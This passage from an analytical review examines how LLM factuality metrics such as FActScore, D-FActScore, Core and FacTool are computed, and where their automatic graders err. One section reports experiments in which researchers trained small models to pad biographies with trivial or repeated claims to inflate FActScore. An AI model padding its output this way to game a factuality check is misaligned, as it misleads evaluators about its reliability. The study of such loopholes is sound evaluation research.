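All three systems did worse on less famous people. ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the least famous. PerplexityAI's precision roughly halved over the same range, even though it uses search. Precision also dropped towards the end of each biography, which a test made only of short questions would miss. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with facts that are common in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

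PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate which sentences to trust.

The agreement figures, which indicate how reliable the labels are, are raw percentages that include agreement by chance. If both annotators used the three labels in the proportions shown in the table, 96%, 90% and 88% agreement would correspond to kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. These are good values, but they are lowest for the system with the fewest unsupported claims, where each mislabelled claim matters most. About 70% of the disagreements came from claims that are debatable, which breaks the first assumption. For example, Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but according to the text, someone else had invented the metal detector decades before he patented one. Another 21% of the disagreements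 were annotator mistakes.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In 13, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven others, the annotator had read the whole page and found no mention of something that should have been there, such as a film role. Three were annotation errors, typically because the evidence was on a different Wikipedia page. Five were subjective statements. PerplexityAI had copied some of these from Wikipedia, including a critic's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman, which it presented as fact.

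Min and colleagues tested Wikipedia's coverage by searching the whole web for evidence of 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support. They found evidence for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which her Wikipedia page did not mention. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was good enough.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked the same biography claims against the web and against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and precision fell by about 20 points for methods that produce long answers. An automatic verifier made these judgements from short extracts of a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so it probably missed some supporting evidence. Even so, a model will lose points for correct claims that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

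### The automatic estimator

Labelling 500 biographies at $4 each costs $2,000 for every new model. Min and colleagues therefore built an estimator that does the work automatically.

A program cuts the biography into sentences, and InstructGPT splits each sentence into claims. For each claim, a search tool retrieves the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A language model then receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". If the model's probabilities are available, the estimator compares the probability of "True" with that of "False". ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so the estimator looks for "True" or "False" in its reply instead.

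An optional extra check, called nonparametric probability, uses a model that hides one token (a word or piece of a word) of the claim at a time. The model estimates how likely the hidden token is by comparing the gap with phrases in a body of reference text, whereas a conventional language model would rely on what it had memorized. The check averages these likelihoods over the claim and accepts the claim if the average passes a threshold. In the ensemble version, a claim counts as supported only if it passes both the true-or-false question and the nonparametric check.

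The second check helps when a language model relies on a stereotype instead of the evidence. One claim was that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. The true-or-false method accepted it, probably because of his name, but the nonparametric check rejected it based on a passage describing him as a Canadian architect.

Min and colleagues tested the estimator with two language models as graders, ChatGPT and a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model LLaMA that was trained to follow instructions. The table gives the three scores estimated with each grader, with the difference from the human score in brackets.

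| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) |
| LLaMA ensemble | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) |
| ChatGPT ensemble | 37.3 (−5.2) | 53.6 (−4.7) | 62.8 (−8.7) |
| Random labels | 50.0 (+7.5) | 50.0 (−8.3) | 50.0 (−21.5) |

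The automatic grader needs retrieved passages to score accurately. Without them, ChatGPT gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 82.1, nearly double the score from human graders. The choice of search tool made almost no difference.

### How wrong labels produce a right average

According to the paper's abstract, the estimator has "less than a 2% error rate". That figure depends on using different versions of the estimator for different systems, because no single version stays below 2 points for InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. The LLaMA ensemble is off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by almost 10 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with retrieval is off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but it overestimates the score of ChatGPT's own biographies by nearly 7. Choosing the right version for a new model would require human labels, which the estimator is meant to replace.

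The figure also measures error only in the average, where wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims offset each other, as in the earlier example of 100 claims. The random labels in the last row of the table show how many mistakes a small error can hide. Take 400 claims from equally long InstructGPT biographies, of which 170 (42.5%) are supported. A coin toss wrongly passes about 115 of the 230 unsupported claims and wrongly fails about 85 of the 170 supported ones. About half of the labels are wrong, but the average is off by only 30 claims out of 400, or 7.5 points. LLaMA with retrieval is off by 14.1 points on InstructGPT, so by this measure it is a worse grader than a coin toss.

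In an appendix, Min and colleagues also report accuracy on single claims, measured as the F1 for finding unsupported ones. Human annotators had split the biographies into claims, so splitting mistakes don't affect these scores. ChatGPT with retrieval reaches 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's, while the LLaMA ensemble reaches 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3. ChatGPT is thus more accurate on single claims for all three systems, yet its average is further off for two of them. Most of its mistakes are unsupported claims marked as supported, so they add up, while the LLaMA ensemble errs in both directions on those two systems and its mistakes partly cancel out.

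LLaMA with retrieval is the most extreme case. Its estimate for PerplexityAI is off by 0.1 points, the smallest error in the table, but its F1 there is 51.1. F1 is never lower than both precision and recall, so either the grader missed at least about half of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, or at least about half of the claims it flagged were supported. It would be little help to a reader who wanted to know which sentences in a biography to distrust.

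Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that ChatGPT made when grading claims with retrieval. In 70% of them, none of the five retrieved passages contained direct evidence for or against the claim. These mistakes are hard to fix with a better search tool. To find out that an actor was not in a certain film, for example, a grader has to read the entire page and notice that the film is missing. In another 17%, irrelevant passages led ChatGPT to the wrong label, and it gave the right one when it was shown only the right passage. It misread the right passage in one case (3%).

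### Does the ranking survive?

Min and colleagues defend the estimator as a tool for comparing models, and do not say it is reliable on single claims. Both versions they recommend, the LLaMA ensemble and ChatGPT with retrieval, rank the three systems in the same order as the human annotators did. The team then ran both versions on 6,500 new biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models and 500 from human writers, which would have cost $26,000 to label by hand. The two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.99.

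FActScore used these scores to compare models that nobody had tested on long answers before. Human-written biographies scored well above those from every model, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored well above the open models. Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters, both scored around 40%, although Vicuna made about 46 claims per biography and Alpaca about 17.

A preserved ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Suppose a grader always passes a share *s* of the supported claims and a share *u* of the unsupported ones. If a model's true score is *p*, the grader will report

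estimate = *s* × *p* + *u* × (1 − *p*) = *u* + (*s* − *u*) × *p*

This is a straight line in *p*, so if *s* is larger than *u*, meaning the grader is better than chance, it will rank every model correctly and its scores will correlate perfectly with the true ones. The scores can still be far off. With *s* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.2, a model whose true score is 40% gets 48%, and one whose true score is 90% gets 83%. The estimate is exactly right only for a model whose true score is 67%. In real graders, *s* and *u* change with the style of the text. That may be why LLaMA with retrieval ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, and why the LLaMA ensemble shrank the 13-point gap between them to 3 points.

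Lage and Ostermann (2025) provide a good test of this reasoning in *OpenFActScore*. They replaced the original graders with four newer open models and ran them on the same human-labelled biographies.

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
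| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

All four graders rank the systems correctly, even Olmo, which overrates InstructGPT by almost 25 points. As the formula predicts, each grader is most generous to the weakest system and becomes less generous, or too strict, as the true score rises. Qwen is nearly perfect on InstructGPT but 19 points too low on PerplexityAI, so a developer who validated it only on InstructGPT would have had good reason to trust it.

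Lage and Ostermann then rescored ten of the models that Min and colleagues had scored, using Olmo to split the biographies into claims and Gemma to judge the claims. The new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with both sets of original scores, but GPT-4 scored 73.1 with the original ChatGPT grader, 59.9 with the LLaMA ensemble and 50.1 with the new pair. The new scores may be low partly because of how Olmo splits sentences, since Gemma's scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were not too low when people had split the sentences into claims.

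Models with very different scores ranked in the same order whichever grader was used. The order of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, whose scores were close, depended on the grader. GPT-4 led by 1.5 points with the ChatGPT grader, trailed by 0.5 with the LLaMA ensemble and led by 3.6 with the new pair. FActScore can therefore separate a good model from a poor one with almost any competent grader, but a difference of two or three points between models means little, as does a score reported without its grader.

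There is less evidence for other kinds of text. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT for summaries of ten research papers on language processing and checked them against an archive of such papers. The estimated score was 73.6, compared with 66.2 from human labels. This error is similar to the larger ones for biographies, but ten summaries are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### FActScore in 2025 and 2026

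Researchers still use the method, usually with a newer model in place of both InstructGPT and the original graders. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash split answers to 500 of the biography prompts into claims and grade them against each person's Wikipedia article. They dropped subjective claims, which removes one source of dispute. GPT-4o did best of five models, with 79% of its claims correct, but only 53% of its sentences were graded correct as a whole. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to split answers and check the claims.

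Other papers have changed the procedure itself. *It's All Training* (2026), which uses DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, separates claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims that it cannot settle. It also computes the margin of error by resampling whole answers, because claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together and treating them as independent would overstate the score's precision. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) uses evidence from other Wikipedia pages as well as the subject's own, and reports that checking about 90,000 claims took 36 hours on one consumer graphics card. After testing the method on a Chinese translation of the original data, it concludes that grading long answers remains difficult, especially outside English.

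AI companies still use FActScore's prompts but have changed nearly everything else. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader is o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It lists the relevant claims in each biography, then checks them in batches of ten with a web browser and marks each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong. With browsing on, it measured 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3, which was grading its own answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) also treats a lower FActScore as better, and VentureBeat reported that the model "scored 2.97% on FActScore", down from 9.89%. FActScore was originally the share of claims that are supported, so under that definition 2.97% would mean that almost everything the model wrote was unsupported.

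These figures can't be compared with GPT-4o's 79%, because the graders and knowledge sources differ and the newer systems could search the web while writing. Very low error rates are also harder to measure accurately. If 99% of a model's claims are true, a grader that catches every false claim but wrongly fails 1% of the true ones will report an error rate of about 2%, double the real one. OpenAI used a similar grader on ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found that people agreed with 75% of its verdicts. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and judged that the grader had usually been right, because it had found errors that the human checkers missed.

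## Biographies that score well and still mislead

FActScore checks each claim separately, so it misses errors that appear only when a reader puts the claims together. It also counts a trivial claim as much as an informative one. A biography can therefore score close to 100% and still give the reader a false idea of the person or very little information about them.

### One biography, several people

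Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model merged two people with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970, into one man with both dates. Each date is on a Wikipedia page about a Dick Hanley, so the text gets a FActScore of 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

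Chiang and Lee had given the model five Wikipedia passages that a search returned for the name. The model merged passages about different men but did not invent anything. They tested 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 people on average. Min and colleagues had avoided such names when they built FActScore, choosing only people whose name leads to a single Wikipedia page.

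The proposed fix, D-FActScore, adds two steps between splitting the text into claims and checking them. A language model first groups the claims by the person each one seems to describe to a reader with no other knowledge. The grader then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group against that page alone. The score is still the share of supported claims. All the claims about Dick Hanley form one group, so if the swimmer's page fits best, the death date counts as unsupported.

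In another example, a biography of John Hemming begins with the explorer, then gives him the schooling of a second John Hemming and the Oxford physics degree of a third. It scores 100% on one measure but 71% on the other. The score doesn't drop when a text describes each person separately. For example, an answer about Joseph F. Smith that describes a church president and then, separately, a Pennsylvania politician scores 87% on both measures.

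Three annotators computed both scores by hand for 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give the average number of people a reader would think each biography describes and the average number its facts are actually about.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people | Actual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
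| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu, another open model, on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, but Tulu was better at telling people apart.

The automatic version of D-FActScore detects only part of this, lowering Llama's score by 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 when annotators did the scoring. It also needs a knowledge source that is already organized by person, as Wikipedia is. On the open web, a grader would first have to work out which pages are about the same Dick Hanley.

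True claims can also combine into a falsehood even when no names are confused. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, but one does not cause the other, and neither FActScore nor D-FActScore checks that link.

### Padding with safe claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect FActScore. To see how much padding can raise the score, they trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write bad biographies full of either trivial facts or repetition. The table gives the models' scores with and without Core, the proposed fix.

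| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's trivial biographies beat Mistral's ordinary ones by 28 points. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know a fact about a person before it can repeat it. The loophole matters because developers have trained models to score well on FActScore.

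Core selects which claims the grader will count. It starts from a short list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous". A small language model estimates how likely a claim is to be true given each statement. The highest of these probabilities is *p*, and the claim's weight is −log *p*. A claim with *p* = 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while a surprising one with *p* = 0.05 has a weight of 3. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. It drops any claim that follows directly from the list and checks that the selected claims are faithful to the sentences they came from.

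Suppose a biography of Biden makes ten distinct, informative claims, of which five are supported, so it scores 50%. If the model adds ten variations on "Biden is a person", 15 of the 20 claims are supported and the score rises to 75%. Core removes all ten additions, which returns the score to 50%.

Jiang and colleagues also took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims and appended padding. With enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with Core. These tests show that Core resists manipulation, but not that it selects the claims a person would, because nobody labelled which ones were worth counting. On ordinary answers to medical questions, Core lowered the score from 83.4% to 71.3%, and without such labels it is hard to tell how much of that drop is justified.

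### How much a claim should contain

Both failures depend on how a grader splits the text. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" passes because the claim no longer shows which Dick Hanley the biography was about. Padding can happen without any intent to cheat, because a grader that splits text finely turns one sentence about a singer's career into several claims, such as "*ASAP* is a television programme".

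Adding context to a claim would expose the merged identity. "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970" is false whichever page the grader opens. But the claim now also covers his sport and birth year. If a model gave the right date of death but the wrong birth year, the grader would mark both the death claim and the birth claim false.

Splitting an answer into claims that are too small can change its meaning. *VetScore* gives a clear example, in which an answer stated that old age combined with a brain lesion signals a higher risk of early death. The splitter produced that claim but also two that the answer had not made, one that old age signals a higher risk and another that a brain lesion does.

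Bouchard and colleagues describe a different problem with small claims. Some methods look for errors by turning each claim into a question, asking the model that question several times and treating inconsistent answers as a warning. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give different answers that are all correct. The full sentence lists all five professions, so the question made from it has one complete answer.

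### Checkable claims, qualifiers and whole sentences

VeriScore, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could show to be true or false. It leaves out opinions and advice, which removes many of the disputes that FActScore's annotators had. Its splitter uses the three previous sentences and the next one as context, replaces pronouns, and keeps details of time and place inside the claim. Claimify, published by Metropolitansky and Larson in 2025, also checks each sentence for ambiguous wording before splitting it. If the context doesn't make the meaning clear, Claimify leaves the sentence out instead of choosing a meaning.

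When a claim keeps its details, one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a two-sentence text. The first sentence places France in Europe, and the second puts its population in 2026 at 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. VeriScore extracts one claim from each sentence, so if only the year is wrong, the population claim fails and the text scores 1/2. Splitting that claim further gives "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a source that includes the overseas departments would contradict.

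TriQua stores the population as a core fact with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The grader receives all three parts together, which makes it clear which population the text means, but it marks each part separately. If the year is wrong, three of the text's four parts are still right, so the text scores 3/4. TriQua also counts a repeated qualifier only once. For example, a sentence about the two trophies Ronaldo won while at Corinthians gives two facts that both mention the club, but the grader counts the club as one part.

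The three authors compared TriQua with human scores for 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study. With a large Qwen model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which splits text into bare facts without qualifiers. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models tested, but its lead over VeriScore was always less than one point. The comparison may slightly favour TriQua, because the human scores count small claims, as TriQua does.

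*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. For each sentence, it draws a graph whose points are people, places, dates and other entities, and a line joins two points if the sentence states a checkable connection between them. If the graph is in one piece and no two points are more than three lines apart, the grader checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each connection, using the full sentence as context. When the evidence does not settle a connection, the method writes a new claim about it and searches again. On three test sets, ElementCheck had the best average score across five models.

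It gives one verdict per sentence, however, so a single false connection fails the whole sentence. This helps a reader decide which sentences to distrust, but it loses the partial credit that FActScore was designed to provide. Whole sentences are also harder to judge consistently. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims but only 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences.

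The veterinary grader VetScore keeps every claim instead of filtering some out, because dropping an important one could endanger an animal. It checks each claim against the excerpts that the answer cites, then weights the claim by the harm it could cause if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A language model rates this harm from 1 to 5, and the weight is that rating raised to the power 2.426. The developers chose this exponent so that claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight if all five ratings were equally common.

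A drug dose (rated 5) therefore counts about 50 times as much as the definition of an abbreviation (rated 1). If an answer contains one of each and only the definition is supported, it scores 2%, whereas FActScore's formula would give 50%. Raising the score to 50% would take about 50 harmless supported claims, so padding has little effect.

The harm ratings are less reliable than the verdicts on support. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with several annotators, was 0.62 when veterinary experts judged whether an excerpt supported a claim and 0.46 when they judged harm. Weighting by harm also made little difference to which passages scored well. Gemini 3.6 Flash's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' weighted scores when it considered harm and 0.77 when it ignored harm.

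### How much the splitting changes the score

Wanner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that scores depend on how a text is split into claims. The size of the effect varies with the text. Jiang and colleagues replaced FActScore's splitting instructions with those from Wanner's team, which aim for even smaller claims. The score for Mistral's ordinary biographies barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.9%, but the score for the trivial biographies fell from 83.0% to 75.9%.

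How a sentence is split into claims has a larger effect when one failed claim fails the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports a test in which the same small model split sentences from ChatGPT's biographies using two sets of instructions, while the model that checked the claims stayed the same. FActScore's instructions produced 11.1 claims per sentence and a macro-F1 of 73.7 for the final verdicts, compared with 2.9 claims per sentence and a macro-F1 of 82.8 for VeriScore's.

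Much of that gap could come from errors on single claims adding up, because each extra claim gives a fully supported sentence another chance to fail. Across all six test sets the gap was smaller, 65.5 against 69.8. A method that split texts too little, into an average of only 1.7 claims each, did no better. It scored about 66, although it used different models.

Other evidence suggests that splitting answers into claims is nearly a solved problem. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the answer, 13 (3.2%) were not self-contained, and three claims were missing. In the *VetScore* review, 11 of the 120 passages (9%) were faulty. Correcting them changed their scores by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

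These findings are compatible because the reviews looked for mistakes by a capable splitter following one set of instructions, while the comparisons changed the instructions. Two sets of instructions can both produce faultless claims and still give different scores. For example, the sentence about Ylona Garcia's three television programmes scored 50% when Min and colleagues split it into eight claims. A list of only the three appearances would also be faithful to the sentence, but it would score 33%, because Wikipedia confirms one of them. A FActScore is therefore comparable only with others that used the same splitting instructions, and preferably the same splitting model.

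An average can also hide large changes in individual passages. Of the 11 faulty passages in the veterinary review, four kept the same score after correction, two scored higher and five scored lower. One dropped from a perfect 1.000 to 0.733. A drop like that matters to a vet reading the passage, though it hardly matters to a developer who wants an average over many answers.

A review of this kind would also miss a padded or merged biography. "Biden is a human" is self-contained and faithful to a text that states it. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" has no pronoun to replace and no missing date, so a reviewer who did not know there were two Dick Hanleys would have no reason to mark it faulty.

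## FacTool: checking claims with search engines, code and databases

FActScore looks up every claim in Wikipedia, which cannot be used to check whether a program works, a sum is right or a cited paper exists. *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) gives the grader a separate tool for each of these checks, and Google for ordinary factual claims.

FacTool checks an answer in five steps. A language model extracts the claims from the answer, then writes queries for each claim. A query can be a search phrase, a test for a program or a line of Python. FacTool sends the queries to the right tool, collects the results as evidence and judges each claim, either by asking the language model whether the evidence supports it or by a simple comparison. If any claim is false, FacTool counts the whole answer as false.

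### Four tasks, four meanings of "fact"

The documentation for GAIR-NLP's *FacTool* software has a worked example for each task. In the task for factual questions, a fact is a statement that search results support. The answer checked in that example says that Graham Neubig, a computer scientist and one of FacTool's authors, is a professor at MIT. GPT-4 wrote two search queries, "Graham Neubig current position" and "Is Graham Neubig a professor at MIT?", and Google returned ten snippets. Several listed him at Carnegie Mellon University, while one apparently came from a talk he gave at MIT. GPT-4 marked the claim false and corrected it.

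FacTool treats a whole program as one claim. In the example, the program has to count the triples of numbers in a list that add up to a multiple of 3. GPT-4 chose three test inputs (5, 10 and 3) and wrote three other programs for the same task. All four programs returned 1, 36 and 0 when run in Python, so FacTool passed the answer. FacTool has no known correct output to compare against, so it treats the result that most of the generated programs return as correct. A program is therefore "factual" if it behaves like the language model's own attempts.

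The majority answer can be wrong. One problem asks how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below *n* that are divisible by 11 or 13. For *n* = 100 the answer is 3, because 77 contains two sevens and 78 contains one. The program under test counted 77 only once and returned 2. When ChatGPT wrote the three comparison programs, two of them had the same bug, so the majority answer was also 2. GPT-4's programs all returned 3, which revealed the error.

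For arithmetic, FacTool extracts each calculation and turns it into a line of Python that prints True or False. The example adds a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip to a grocery bill of $7,023,116. The answer gets the fee right ($1,755,779) but gives the total as $8,779,902, which is $1,000 too much. Because one of its two claims is false, the answer as a whole is false. In this task, FacTool counts a calculation as factual if it is correct, even if the problem didn't call for it.

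FacTool counts a citation as true if its title, authors and year match a record in Google Scholar. The example cites *Data Mining: Concepts and Techniques* by Han, Kamber and Pei (2011). The search returned a 2013 work with a similar title by another author, so FacTool reported that the citation's title, authors and year were wrong. But the textbook is real, and its third edition came out in 2011 under those three names. FacTool also doesn't check whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it, so a real but irrelevant paper would pass.

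### Tools against a model checking itself

Chern and colleagues compared FacTool with self-check, in which the language model looks for errors in a claim, explains them and gives a verdict without using any tools. The name is only loosely accurate for GPT-4, which was checking answers written by ChatGPT. The table gives F1 scores with "true" as the positive label. "GPT-4 alone" means self-check with three worked examples in the instructions. The column for labelling everything true is calculated from the number of true items, shown in brackets.

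| Items judged | Everything labelled true | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FacTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims (177 of 233 true) | 86.3 | 86.6 | 89.1 |
| Answers to factual questions (23 of 50) | 63.0 | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| Programs (109 of 164) | 79.9 | 85.3 | 92.1 |
| Calculations (246 of 284) | 92.8 | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| Solutions to maths problems (47 of 100) | 63.9 | 70.6 | 80.4 |
| Citations (33 of 186) | 30.1 | 36.7 | 95.2 |
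| Answers with citations (10 of 100) | 18.2 | 21.5 | 94.7 |

Tools helped most with citations. ChatGPT had invented or garbled 153 of the 186 citations, and a false citation looks just like a real one to a model that cannot look it up. GPT-4 alone passed 55 of the 100 answers, but 48 of those contained a false citation. FacTool, which gave GPT-4 access to Google Scholar, passed nine, all correctly, for an F1 of 94.7. Only ten answers were fully correct, so missing one more of them would have lowered the F1 to 88.9.

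### What labelling everything true would score

On factual claims, GPT-4 alone was barely better than a checker that labels everything true, and FacTool added less than 3 points. The next table gives more detail on these 233 claims. Its kappas and its counts of false claims caught and true claims wrongly failed are calculated from the percentages that Chern and colleagues published.

| Checker | Accuracy | F1 for "true" | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims wrongly failed (of 177) | Kappa |
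|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything labelled true | 76.0% | 86.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT alone, no examples | 75.5% | 84.9 | 16 | 17 | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT with FacTool | 74.2% | 81.3 | 43 | 47 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 alone, three examples | 79.8% | 86.6 | 34 | 25 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 with FacTool | 84.1% | 89.1 | 45 | 26 | 0.60 |

ChatGPT with FacTool has the lowest accuracy and the lowest F1 in the table, below even the checker that does nothing. Chern and colleagues therefore report that ChatGPT did better on its own. But ChatGPT caught 43 of the 56 false claims with FacTool and only 16 without it. With FacTool, it also marked 47 true claims as false, which would annoy a user but might be acceptable if a person reviews everything the checker flags. Accuracy and F1 for "true" obscure this trade-off because three quarters of the claims are true.

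Other test sets are even more lopsided. BingCheck, a set of claims from a chatbot's answers, has 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, so labelling everything true would be 98.8% accurate. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, kept only 100 of the true claims for this reason. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, is imbalanced the other way, because fact-checkers had refuted most of its claims. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, note that a checker answering "refuted" every time would be right on 66 of their 100 AVeriTeC claims. The standard version of their own checker was right on 65.

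FacTool's lead over GPT-4 alone, 196 correct verdicts against 186, is also small for claims that come from only 50 answers. Chern and colleagues labelled the claims themselves, as a group, so there is no measure of how often two of them would have agreed independently. Some labels are strict. They labelled as false the claim that the digital artwork *Everydays: The First 5000 Days* sold for $69 million, because the price was $69.3 million. FacTool also judged the claim false, and they list this verdict among its successes, but a more lenient annotator would have counted it as an error.

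### From claims to whole answers

On factual questions, FacTool with GPT-4 has an F1 of 89.1 for individual claims but only 71.8 for whole answers. Answers contained 4.7 claims on average, and one false claim makes the whole answer false, so only 46% of the answers were true even though 76% of the claims were.

FacTool's own mistakes accumulate in the same way. It wrongly failed 15% of the true claims. If those mistakes were independent, a fully true answer of average length would pass about 48% of the time (0.853 to the power 4.66). FacTool actually passed 14 of the 23 fully true answers, or 61%. It did better on answers that contained an error, wrongly passing 2 of 27, because one failed claim fails the whole answer, even if FacToolyields that result by failing a true claim and missing the false one.

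Part of the drop occurs because fewer answers than claims are true. A baseline that labels everything true also scores much lower on answers (63.0) than on claims (86.3). FacTool beats that baseline by more on answers (9 points) than on claims (3 points), and FacTool's accuracy falls only from 84% on claims to 78% on answers.

In mathematics the gap has a different cause, since a solution can be wrong even if every calculation in it is right. FacTool with GPT-4 judged 98% of the calculations correctly but passed 20 of the 53 wrong solutions. In one problem, Kylar buys 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. ChatGPT charged full price for all of them. The multiplication was right, so FacTool accepted a total of $26,823,825 when the correct one was $21,459,061.

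The choice of level can change which model looks better. Chern and colleagues used FacTool with GPT-4 to grade five chatbots on 60 prompts, treating its verdicts as correct. Claude-v1 beat Google's Bard on claims, 64.0% to 61.2%, but Bard had more fully correct answers, 33.3% to 26.7%. (That is a difference of four answers.)

OpenAI uses a milder rule for whole answers, counting only those with at least one major error. In its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims have a minor or major error, and 4.8% of its answers have a major one. The answers contained seven or eight claims each, so about 29% of them would fail if every error counted and errors were independent. The two measures also rank two of OpenAI's older models differently. The model o3 had a slightly lower rate of false claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more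 of its answers had a major error (22.0% against 20.6%).

### Good evidence, wrong verdict

Chern and colleagues examined FacTool's errors on factual questions and found that it sometimes failed even when it had retrieved the right evidence. To check the false claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, it retrieved one snippet giving Jupiter's density as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and Saturn's as 0.687, and another naming Saturn as the least dense planet in the solar system. GPT-4 concluded that both snippets supported the claim.

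ChatGPT made more of these mistakes. It rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie is an American invention, on the grounds that a Japanese man, Makoto Hagiwara, created it in San Francisco. It also rejected the statement that Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice, because the statement did not mention that she was the first Latina on the court. Chern and colleagues say such reasoning is why ChatGPT scored lower with FacTool than without it.

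Conflicting sources caused other failures. For the claim that Jupiter's density is 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre, one snippet gave 1.326 and another 1.33. These figures barely conflict, since 1.326 rounds to 1.33, and FacTool's explanation included rounding as a possible reason for the difference. Chern and colleagues still count FacTool's verdict as a mistake.

Some claims are too vague for a true-or-false label. FacTool labelled as true the claim that people all over the world enjoy fortune cookies, based on evidence that bakers make about 3 billion a year, mostly for Americans. The authors had labelled the claim false, but they call it ambiguous in their paper, and a reader could reasonably defend either label.

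### Tool-using checkers in 2025 and 2026

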